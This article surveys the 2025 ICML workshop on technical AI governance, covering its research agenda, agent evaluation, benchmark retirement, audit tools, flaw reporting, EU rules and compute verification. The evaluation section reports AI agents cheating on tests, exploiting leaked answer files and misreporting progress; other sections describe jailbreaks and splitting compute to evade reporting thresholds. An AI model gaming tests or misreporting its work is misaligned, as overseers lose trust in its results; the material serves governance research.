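# The ICML Workshop on Technical AI Governance (TAIG), Vancouver 2025, and its second edition in Seoul, 2026

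## From a research agenda to a workshop, 2024 to July 2025

The Workshop on Technical AI Governance was held in Vancouver on Saturday 19 July 2025 as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Technical AI governance (TAIG) covers technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Examples include designing a test of what a model can do, finding a way for an outside auditor to examine a company's model without being able to copy it, and working out how a government could check how much computing power a training run used. A second workshop followed in Seoul in July 2026. A separate series, the International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance, shares the initials TAIG. Borghesi (2025) announced that workshop for Bologna in October 2025.

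ICML is one of the largest annual conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. ICML (2025) counted more than 8,000 attendees that year and 3,260 papers in the main track, with an acceptance rate of 27%. Workshops follow the main conference. ICML describes them as an informal forum for emerging questions, gives each a single day, and asks organisers to focus more on open problems and interdisciplinary work than the main track does. It received about 150 workshop proposals for 2025, and the programme had 33 workshops. In its advice to applicants, ICML favours first or second editions over long-running series and gives "AI Safety" as an example of a theme too broad to stand out. A first workshop on technical AI governance fitted that advice well.

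The Vancouver papers were non-archival, so they do not appear in any proceedings. Trustworthy AI for Good, a later ICML workshop, uses the term in *ICML 2026 Workshop* for work that authors may also submit to or publish at other venues. Many authors therefore bring early results to workshops to hear objections before they write the full paper, and some bring finished work from elsewhere. Acceptance means less than it does in the main track, and the numbers in a workshop paper may change before a journal or conference publishes them.

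### The position paper of 2024

The workshop grew out of two papers from 2024. The first was *Position Paper: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, by Anka Reuel and Trond Arne Undheim of Stanford University, Lisa Soder of the European technology policy think tank interface, and Ben Bucknall, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They surveyed policy documents from public institutions in the EU, the US and China, and asked which technical tools each proposed action presupposed and whether those tools existed.

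Often they did not. Soder, in *Position Paper at ICML*, gives the example of evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the US Executive Order 14110 (revoked by President Trump in January 2025) both required developers of powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks" or "dual-use" capabilities. For a wide range of risk scenarios, nobody had yet built an evaluation. Where one existed, it was uncertain how accurately it measured what it was supposed to, and so how far a regulator should trust the result.

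Bucknall's favourite example is watermarking, which means hiding a machine-readable signal in AI-generated text or images so that software can recognise them. Bucknall (2025) recalls in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* that policymakers took up the idea with enthusiasm while researchers did not know whether anyone could build a watermark that survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. Rewording may be enough to remove one from text. He also thought it unclear what the policymakers wanted watermarks to achieve, a separate problem that better engineering would not fix.

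The position paper ended by asking machine learning researchers to work on the missing tools and to collaborate more closely with policymakers, since government bodies needed more technical expertise to write and enforce rules. An earlier forum post, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, had also argued that governance needed engineers, and listed safety evaluations and forecasts of hardware trends among the jobs to do. The position paper added a comparison with policy texts and reached researchers who could do the work. It appears in ICML's proceedings, and Soder presented it at the conference on 23 July 2024, according to interface's *Mind the Gap* (2024).

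### The Open Problems agenda

The second paper, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), came out the same month. It turned the complaint about missing tools into a research agenda with 101 numbered example questions. Its 33 authors include Soder and Robert Trager of Oxford. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in April 2025.

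They define technical AI governance, as above, as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They use "technical" to refer to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. This includes company policies and international agreements as well as laws.

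Reuel and colleagues see three uses for such work. It can *identify* where governance is needed. For example, someone who follows progress in video generation can better predict the risk of deepfakes and make the case for a response. It can *inform* the choice between options, for example by supplying a better model of how a particular harm would come about, so that policy can target it. And it can *enhance* the options. If researchers found robust ways to evaluate a model with only black-box access (sending it inputs and reading its outputs without seeing its internals), outside auditors could examine more systems and regulators could enforce safety requirements more easily.

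Figures that Bucknall cites show the need for the first two uses. They come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on what they disclose. Developers averaged 89% for reporting their models' capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for their systems' impact on the world. Bucknall cautions that the low impact score may reflect ignorance as much as secrecy, because nobody, including the developers, has a good way to measure impact.

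The agenda organises the field in a grid of capacities and targets. A *capacity* is something a governing body needs to be able to do, and a *target* is the part of AI development or use that it acts on. The team first searched titles and abstracts for work on specifically technical governance and found nothing, so it searched AI governance in general and drew up a list of capacities. Five outside experts then criticised the list, and the team added the targets in response to their comments. More than 30 researchers and practitioners took part in the later rounds of revision. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the views of the experts involved and that no ground truth exists to test it against.

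Four of the six capacities pair with each of the four targets. The table lists one or two of the open problems for each pair.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Identifying problematic training data | Telling AI training from other workloads | Reliable evaluations | Evaluating effects on users and society |
| Access | Letting outsiders study datasets while preserving privacy | Providing computing resources | Letting outsiders study models | Access to user logs |
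| Verification | Confirming what data a model learned from | Confirming where chips are and what they run | Proof that a developer really trained a model | Verifiable audits |
| Security | Preventing the extraction of training data | Anti-tamper hardware | Preventing model theft | Models that resist modification |

The other two capacities, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, are not broken down by target because they apply to all of the targets. Operationalisation means translating principles and legal requirements into technical procedures or standards. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking AI development and its effects as a whole, from trends in computing power to the supply chain for chips.

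Assessment answers an open question, such as what data a model learned from, while verification confirms or refutes a specific claim, such as that a developer trained the model on a particular dataset. Verifying that claim is difficult because the developer may have shown the verifier a clean dataset and trained the model on another.

### An example: verifying compute

The agenda lists two open problems in the grid cell for verification and compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. These problems give a fair idea of how far most of the grid is from having working tools.

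One is the location of chips. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, but smuggling them is straightforward, and there is no technical way to tell where a chip is or who owns it once it has left the country. A possible remedy is a network of trusted servers that send the chip a challenge and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server, but a slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. The method also has to confirm that the reply came from the right chip and not from another device that a smuggler left near the server. For this, the agenda suggests identifiers that are hard to forge, such as physical unclonable functions, which use the tiny random differences between chips from the same factory as a fingerprint.

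An inspector might also want to confirm that a large batch of chips is still together in one data centre and that nobody has resold part of it. Reuel and colleagues suggest setting a computing task that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in the time allowed. They also mention the simpler alternative of sending people to look.

The other problem is verifying workloads. A developer may want to prove which chips trained its model and for how long. A cloud company may want to show that nobody used its machines for a large, unreported training run; the US executive order, while in force, required reports on runs above 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). One approach relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot interfere with. It would run a program on given inputs and return the output with a digital signature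 attesting that the computation ran as intended. In a more private version, the chip would publish only a hash, a short code computed from the inputs and outputs. The owner could keep the data secret and later prove what had run by producing the same hash again. According to the agenda, chips already on the market lacked the firmware for this, and the extra computation might be prohibitive in the largest clusters.

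In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that doesn't need the special hardware. At intervals during training, the developer saves hashed snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), along with a record of how the run was done. A neutral cluster of machines that both sides trust then checks whether training as described would have produced those weights. Randomness makes this check harder, because two runs of the same procedure can produce slightly different weights. Somebody would also have to build a cluster that rival companies or states both trusted, which may be more of a diplomatic problem than an engineering one.

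### Limits, and the line to AI safety

Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools hypothetical and take no position on whether governments should adopt the policies that the tools would serve. They also warn against techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes alone for complex problems that are often about values. Some questions of AI governance have almost no technical side, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions about it.

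Several of the tools are dual-use. Hardware that lets a regulator monitor the largest training runs could also let a government spy on individuals who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. The agenda suggests limiting what the hardware can do, for instance by sharing data only when the owner volunteers it for verification. This would suit two parties who both want to prove something, but it would do little about smuggling, because smugglers would not volunteer their data. Tracking chip locations would therefore still involve a trade-off between enforcement and surveillance.

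The governance aims can also conflict, most clearly access and security. Greater access to a model helps auditors learn about it, but it also helps anyone trying to steal it. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the undisclosed size of a language model's internal layers can be worked out from its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next words. The agenda notes that it is unclear whether this is a practical threat. One possible solution is to let evaluators test a model while its weights stay encrypted. Reuel and colleagues found early work on protocols for this, but no established practice.

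"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" distinguishes TAIG from AI safety by its purpose. TAIG does not aim directly at making AI systems safer, and work that does so counts only where it supports governance. The two fields still overlap, and a safety workshop could often accept a TAIG paper. For example, one of the listed problems is how to make models resist modification, so that users cannot strip out their safeguards. A solution would make a model safer even if no regulator existed, but the problem is included because a solution would also give regulators another option against misuse.

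Another criticism came from Amy X. Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and her co-organisers, who proposed a workshop on *sociotechnical* AI governance for a 2025 conference on human-computer interaction. They observed that the technical agendas dealt with components such as data, models and compute, and wanted more attention to the social structures around those components, which also shape governance decisions. Reuel and colleagues had deliberately placed most such questions outside their scope. This keeps the list workable but leaves out much that determines whether anyone will use the tools.

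### Setting up the workshop

ICML set 10 February 2025 as the deadline for workshop proposals and 18 March as the date for notifying applicants. Eight people organised the workshop. Four had co-written the agenda: Bucknall and Trager, both at the University of Oxford and its Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Reuel at Stanford, and Soder at interface. Three of the four had also co-written the position paper. The other organisers were Carlos Mougan, Siddharth Swaroop, Fazl Barez and Michael A. Osborne.

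In the abstract that ICML published, the organisers closely followed the position paper, arguing that policymakers want to act but the technical knowledge they need is often missing, which may lead to ineffective or harmful policy. They added that this "nascent field" had too few venues for exchanging scholarly work. They had a point, since a paper on locating chips may contain too little machine learning for a machine learning conference and too much engineering for a policy journal. A year later, Soder and Wei still wrote in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field lacked a consistent, dedicated venue.

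The call for papers set deadlines of 7 May for abstracts and 12 May for papers, and a length of four pages. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. A fast track was open to work that had already passed review elsewhere.

More unusually, each submission went to both technical and policy specialists, who can catch different mistakes. A machine learning researcher can tell whether a method works as claimed but may not know whether any regulator has the power or staff to use it, while a policy specialist may know the regulators but be unable to judge the method. But reviewers had four weeks at most, because ICML required all its workshops to notify authors by 9 June, and the papers had little room for full methods or proofs.

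### 19 July 2025

The workshop ran from nine to five. *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025) lists an opening by Soder and Bucknall at 9:00, short talks on selected papers from 10:20 and from 16:20, and closing remarks by the same two organisers at 16:50. The programme also included invited talks, and the papers without a talk appeared as posters.

The extended lunch break combined a poster session with office hours (ICML, *Extended Lunch Break / Poster Session / Office Hours with UK AISI*, 2025). Participants could talk to three public bodies: the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government; the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. In *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*, Soder had also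 announced representatives of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Office hours fit Bucknall's view of how technical experts and policymakers should work together. Policymakers have to tell the experts what they want, he says, though people tend to imagine advice going the other way. His example is compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Engineers can propose several ways of counting that amount, and policymakers may then find that one of them covers far more models than they intended and ask for another. For an hour or two in Vancouver, a researcher with a poster on such a method could ask a possible user whether it addressed the right problem.

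In the evening the organisers held a social near the conference centre, open to anyone interested. The event page, TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), lists 225 attendees, some of whom may not have been at the workshop. Representatives of several government AI institutes used the event to recruit.

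## Vancouver, July 2025: talks and papers on evaluation, auditing and standards

The workshop had four invited speakers. Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute spoke about interpreting tests of AI agents, Victor Ojewale of Brown University about the tools auditors use, and Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about reporting flaws in AI systems. Lucilla Sioli, head of the EU AI Office, described how the EU was preparing to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Of the several accepted papers on the same subjects, three had spotlight talks: a method from Singapore for testing chatbots before release, a proposal for retiring outdated benchmarks, and a way of letting users choose the criteria for judging a model.

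### Why a pass rate can mislead

An agent is an AI system that can plan actions and carry them out using tools such as a web browser. Evaluators usually set an agent many tasks and report its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In *Beyond Pass/Fail*, Ududec objected that pass rates show what an agent accomplishes but not how. His institute therefore also analyses transcripts, the logs of individual attempts, both to find faulty tasks and to follow how agents' abilities are changing. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a transcript contains the instructions, the model's reasoning and comments, its calls to tools and the tools' output.

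An invented example shows the problem. Two agents each pass 40 of 100 tasks. The transcripts of agent A reveal that a tool in the test environment crashed during 30 of its 60 failures. Those 30 tasks are no evidence about the agent, and without them it passed 40 of 70, or 57%. Agent B, in 20 of its 40 passes, found the answer in a file that the test's builders had left in the environment by mistake. Without those 20 tasks it passed 20 of 80, or 25%. Anyone who saw only the pass rates would call the two agents equal. (The corrected figures are still estimates, since the discarded tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.)

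Refusals need different treatment. If agent A had refused 30 tasks because they looked harmful, its score would reflect its safeguards and would be a poor guide to what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. The AI Security Institute lists both bugs and refusals among the reasons a failure may not reflect an agent's true capabilities. Its staff also look for agents that misreport their progress or omit important information, which a pass rate cannot reveal.

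Evaluators have since adopted the method. The British institute published an early case study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, in October 2025 and later built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for transcript analysis, with Meridian Labs. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in December 2025 that models sometimes cheat on agent evaluations. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to find such cases. A large evaluation produces thousands of transcripts, too many for people to read, so evaluators rely on language models, which can misjudge what happened. The British institute's page *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework for checking these automated graders, published ten days before the workshop.

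In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that faulty tasks can lead evaluators to under- or overestimate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a reported 40% could mean a true 20%. They found faults in two widely used benchmarks. τ-bench counted empty responses as successes, and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software bugs, ran too few checks on the fixes, so a wrong fix could pass. The team included Ududec, Longpre and Fazl Barez, one of the workshop's organisers.

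Wei, Guth and colleagues (2025) treated the subject more generally in *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems*. They define agentic evaluations as those in which a system must interact with an environment to complete complex tasks, rather than answer a list of questions. They survey problems with validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to), reliability, replicability and cost. The paper did not have a spotlight talk, and they described it as work in progress. They also wrote that no earlier work had explored these problems. That claim was hard to maintain by the day of the workshop, because Zhu, Jin and colleagues had posted their paper on 3 July.

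### When to retire a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets people compare models and follow progress over time. In a spotlight talk on *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argued that many benchmarks stay in use long after they have stopped working. Developers have little reason to drop a test on which their models do well, and its creators may want to protect their earlier work. The paper lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark, drawn from a literature review.

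| Ground | What has gone wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation | Scores are so near the ceiling that they no longer separate models | MMLU, a broad test of knowledge |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test items | Leaked questions in training data |
| Statistical bias | An uneven mix of cases rewards a shortcut | Calling every case normal when anomalies are rare |
| Annotation errors | The answer key is wrong | Errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions that researchers analysed |
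| Obsolete task | The skill no longer matters | Forming words from a bag of letters |
| Invalid assumptions | Real use has become more complex than the test | Finding one fact in a long text, when applications must combine several |
| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning | Shifts in social conventions |

Retiring a benchmark would take three steps: an assessment, a public report giving reasons and alternatives, and a notice to users. If test items have leaked, the builders can retire only those and keep the rest, but if the task is obsolete, they usually have to drop the whole benchmark. If the builders have moved on or refuse to act, an outside body could retire the benchmark, subject to an appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues sketch how the EU AI Office might do this for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The office would keep a list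 of retired benchmarks, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their technical reports whenever the list changed.

The proposal sets no thresholds, such as how close to a perfect score counts as saturated. San Joaquin and colleagues intend the criteria as soft guidance that develops through precedents, like case law. That makes sense for research, but a company that had to repeat its tests because of a listing would want a firmer rule. For dangerous capabilities, a saturated benchmark cannot show which of two models is more dangerous, but a low score may still be reassuring, so a regulator might want to keep the benchmark as a first screen.

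They also wrote two sample retirement notices, which describe real flaws but follow a hypothetical procedure. One is for the original SWE-bench. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed its tasks in 2024, they filtered out 68.3% of the samples, mainly because the problem descriptions were too vague or the tests could reject correct solutions. In the notice, users are told to switch to SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues found in July 2025 that it had too few tests. Anyone maintaining a list of retired benchmarks would therefore need to monitor the replacements too.

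Maria Eriksson and six colleagues also had a paper at the workshop, an interdisciplinary review titled *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* They found benchmarks to be fragile tools for assessing risk and noted that it is hard to know which ones to trust. San Joaquin and colleagues present their own paper as a partial answer, since a retirement notice at least identifies a benchmark that people should not trust for a particular purpose.

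### What auditors lack

Evaluation is only one stage of an audit. Someone first has to discover that a system may be doing harm, and someone has to act on the findings afterwards. In his talk *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, Ojewale argued that the available tools concentrate on evaluation. He drew on *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 35 people from 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. The researchers also collected 390 tools (over 400 by the time of the talk), including software, checklists and written principles, and sorted them by the stage of an audit at which people use them.

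The largest group, 184 tools, helps auditors choose and manage standards. It includes 75 statements of principles, and only 8% of the group comes with any code or data. The team also found 116 tools for analysing a system's performance, 43 for discovering harms, 13 for advocacy after an audit, and 2 for communicating the results. These counts are a rough guide to which areas are neglected, since one good tool may be more useful than fifty statements of principles. But the interviews also suggested gaps, as auditors often had to adapt existing tools or build their own.

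Many interviewees named access to data as a major obstacle. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," said one auditor from a civil society group. Companies built three-quarters of the official interfaces for auditors in the collection, and the auditors worried that companies could choose what to share. Some had to disclose the purpose of an investigation before they got access. Several interviewees wanted the law to require disclosure. But one journalist preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside, and called inside access a possible trap because the view from inside can be very limited. Solving the access problems in the Open Problems agenda would therefore help many auditors, but some investigations may be stronger without the developer's cooperation.

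Ojewale and colleagues found their interviewees through their own contacts and searched for tools in English, so the results mostly describe North America and Europe. They stopped collecting tools in September 2023, so the collection misses much of the later software for testing language models.

Ojewale added a case study on language. His team had built benchmarks in six languages and found that models' performance varied considerably between them. A regulator who relies on an English-language test may therefore know little about how well the model works for people who write to it in another language.

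### Standard tests and local ones

The auditors in Ojewale's study wanted standards that were more consistent and more specific to the context. Two of the spotlight papers addressed the need for context-specific standards.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) comes mainly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It argues that testing the general foundation model underneath an application is not enough. A finished chatbot also has instructions from its operator, filters and often a store of documents to consult, and any of these can change its behaviour. Earlier research had found that adding a document store can make a model less safe, and that further training on harmless data can weaken its safeguards.

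Their method begins with a list of risks that matter to the organisation. For a government agency, the risks were undesirable content, such as hate speech; specialised advice on law, money or medicine; and political content, which could make the civil service look partisan. The team then wrote 1,600 basic prompts to provoke such responses and used known attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. Some were in Singlish, the local form of English, and the definition of hateful content followed Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act. Testers sent the prompts to the complete application, as a user would, and the safety score was the share of safe responses.

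Free text has no answer key, so the team often used refusal as a proxy for safety. A shop's refund chatbot, for example, should probably decline to discuss self-harm even if its answer would be kind and sensible. In a pilot with two public-facing chatbots, another language model was best at identifying refusals. The team found risks early enough for the developers to address them before release.

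Goh and colleagues publish no scores from the pilot, so readers cannot tell how much the chatbots improved. A chatbot that refused everything would get full marks, and they stress that usefulness needs a separate test. The prompts were single messages and did not cover longer conversations. The paper sets no pass mark, because acceptable risk differs between organisations. Goh and colleagues advise concentrating on present-day harms because they think existential risk offers little practical guidance. That advice suits a public-service chatbot, but it would not suit the UK AI Security Institute, which tests what an attacker could do with the most advanced models. They say that their tests should complement those of the model developers, and warn that the approach could shift the burden away from developers.

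Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) go further in *CALMA* by letting a system's users choose the criteria. CALMA stands for Context-aligned Axes for Language Model Alignment, where an axis is a quality, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy, on which people can rate a model. Participants first learn about the intended use and practise the method on an unrelated example. They then talk freely with the model, label the values they see in its answers, group the labels and agree together on the most relevant ones. The researchers supply no list of values, to avoid steering the result.

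They tried it on a history teaching assistant, with one group of MIT students and another of professionals from India. The students' labels for a single answer about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" to "racially biased". Both groups used the word "bias", but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group was more concerned with race and cultural framing. Counting how often the word appeared in a survey would not have revealed this difference. Participants also argued over whether accuracy and citations were one criterion or two.

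The pilot's groups were not representative, and some early labels, such as "summary" and "introduction", did not express values until the researchers improved the training. People with less power can also go unheard in group discussions. Most importantly, nobody had yet trained or tested a model with the resulting criteria, so whether users would prefer such a model was unknown.

The argument for standard tests is that they make results comparable. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, observe that research groups test agents with different instructions, tools and environments, so it is hard to know whether a better score comes from a better model. If every agency also writes its own local tests, a regulator cannot compare the results, and a company could favour whichever test gives its product the best score.

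The two sides conflict less over procedure than over content. Organisations can agree on how to run, score and report a test while writing the questions for their own users. Goh and colleagues do something like this with a common scoring method and local prompts, although their scores would still not be comparable with those of an agency elsewhere. National AI institutes have tried to combine shared procedures with local knowledge on a larger scale. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a joint exercise, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the work. According to the AI Security Institute,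 the participating countries contributed linguistic as well as technical expertise, and earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method can greatly affect the outcome. That is a good reason to settle the procedure first. International standards are a slower route. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) notes that it is still unclear what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom.

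### Reporting a flaw that several developers share

Many flaws in AI come to light only after release, when outsiders start using a system. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues see three obstacles to fixing these flaws: AI researchers have no habit of reporting them, few companies have a channel for reports, and outside testers lack legal protection. Their remedies come from software security, where reporting norms, channels and legal protections are older. The full argument appeared as a position paper in ICML's main proceedings (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025). Its 34 authors include lawyers and security specialists.

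A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Suppose a university researcher finds one that works on three developers' chatbots. Without an agreed procedure for reporting it, she might tell only one developer, and the other two might never hear of it. She might also tell no one, because probing the safeguards may breach a company's terms of use and lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

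Under the proposal, she would first check the rules of engagement, which state what kinds of testing are acceptable. If she kept to them, she would have a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to take action against good-faith testers. She would then fill in a standard form with what the developer needs to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency, including whether it has already caused harm and whether a malicious actor is involved. The developer's disclosure programme would assess the report and might pay her a reward, called a bug bounty. Because the jailbreak works on several systems, a coordination centre would pass the report to the other two developers and anyone else it might affect, so each could test its own product.

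The comparison with software has limits, because a software company can often remove a bug with a patch, whereas a developer that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may leave many variants working. A centre that collected unfixed jailbreaks would also be a target for thieves, and it would have to decide which companies to trust with a report. Developers would have to offer the safe harbours and let outsiders test for a broad range of problems. At the time of the workshop, Longpre and colleagues were still asking for comments on their form. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim have since written about reporting systems for harms from general-purpose AI in a 2026 conference paper listed by RAND.

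### The European instruments

In the EU, some of this evidence can have legal consequences. In *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, Sioli presented four instruments through which the AI Office would obtain and use it.

The code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, nine days before the talk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, while Meta refused. The requirements took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

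The other three instruments address the shortage of expertise. The AI Office would use a tender on AI safety to pay outside specialists to help it build the capacity for evaluation and enforcement. A network of evaluators would work on the science of testing, including problems such as faulty agent tasks and benchmarks that are no longer useful. The scientific panel consists of up to 60 independent experts, and the Commission was still inviting applications when Sioli spoke. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, the Act allows it to send the AI Office a formal alert. The alert could draw on the kind of outside findings that Longpre wants researchers to report.

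The AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, and watermarks are one way to do this. In another workshop paper, *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Alexander Nemecek, Yuzhou Jiang and Erman Ayday argued that companies could satisfy such rules symbolically, with watermarks that outsiders cannot verify. They proposed technical standards, independent audits and penalties for companies that fall short.

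## Vancouver, July 2025: papers on computing power and verification

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks. Three spotlight talks and several other papers in Vancouver dealt with compute and with ways to check developers' claims about how they used it.

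### Why regulators watch the chips

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking or limiting the chips and computing power it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) makes the case for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because governments can block chip sales. And it is quantifiable, because it can be measured in FLOP. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

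In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that few companies make AI chips, pointing to Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacturing and ASML for manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them could leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

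Finishing a very large training run quickly takes a cluster that is hard to hide. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order, takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, takes less than three days. With only 1,000 chips, the 10^26 FLOP run would take almost eight years.

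### Who owns the supercomputers

The figures in that example are realistic. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) also assume 40% use. The largest system they found, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips with a combined 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. In March 2025 it needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households, and its hardware had cost an estimated $7 billion.

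"Trends in AI Supercomputers" uses public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Cost and power demand doubled roughly every year. If this continued, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

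Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of it and China 15%. This concentration helps a regulator, because a few companies in one country control most of the machines, but it is a disadvantage for other governments, which have to rely on that country's cooperation, and for academics who want to study the most capable models.

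The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and governments publish more than companies do. Pilz and colleagues checked the national shares against other data and consider them robust, but they are unsure whether China's apparent peak of 40% in 2022 was real. A list compiled from announcements can show trends, but an inspector would need a register that owners must complete. The inspector would also have to look beyond the biggest sites, because the largest industrial systems had ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs.

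### Training in many places

Nine gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place, so developers have begun to spread training over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), presented as a spotlight talk, distinguished two developments that policy debates often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates chips at distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In *decentralised* training, volunteers or small firms contribute chips and no central body is in charge.

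Both rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned. This used to require extremely fast connections. Newer algorithms reduce the communication, often by a factor of 500, so ordinary internet speeds may be enough. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines across several continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

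Distributed training by a large company changes fairly little for a regulator, who still knows whom to ask and can find the sites. The greater danger is *compute structuring*, splitting a run among cloud providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could be hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Providers could look for unusual traffic between the jobs, but they would have to share customer information, and long gaps between synchronisations would make the pattern harder to see.

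Decentralised training can also make a system harder to shut down. In a true peer-to-peer network, the remaining machines carry on when some drop out, and there is no operator a court could order to stop. No training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, and models trained with the existing protocols performed worse than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good. It could spread dangerous capabilities, but also counter the power of the largest companies and let people contribute private data without handing it over.

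They expect compute to remain important because the new algorithms reduce communication but not computation, and the largest companies can adopt them too. But a rich actor may be able to afford evasion. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its papers, less than $4 billion of hardware in small nodes can exceed 10^26 FLOP.

### What counts towards a threshold

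A developer can also stay below a threshold by counting only some of its training runs. Suppose it uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large "teacher" model that it never releases. It then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on the teacher's answers, a technique called distillation. If only the second run counts, the smaller model falls below both the American and the European thresholds.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count both. Their first principle is to count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system, including discarded work and data preparation. For example, they note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of R1, the stronger model that DeepSeek used as a teacher. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would allow this omission,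 while the European Commission's draft guidelines of June 2025 would count R1.

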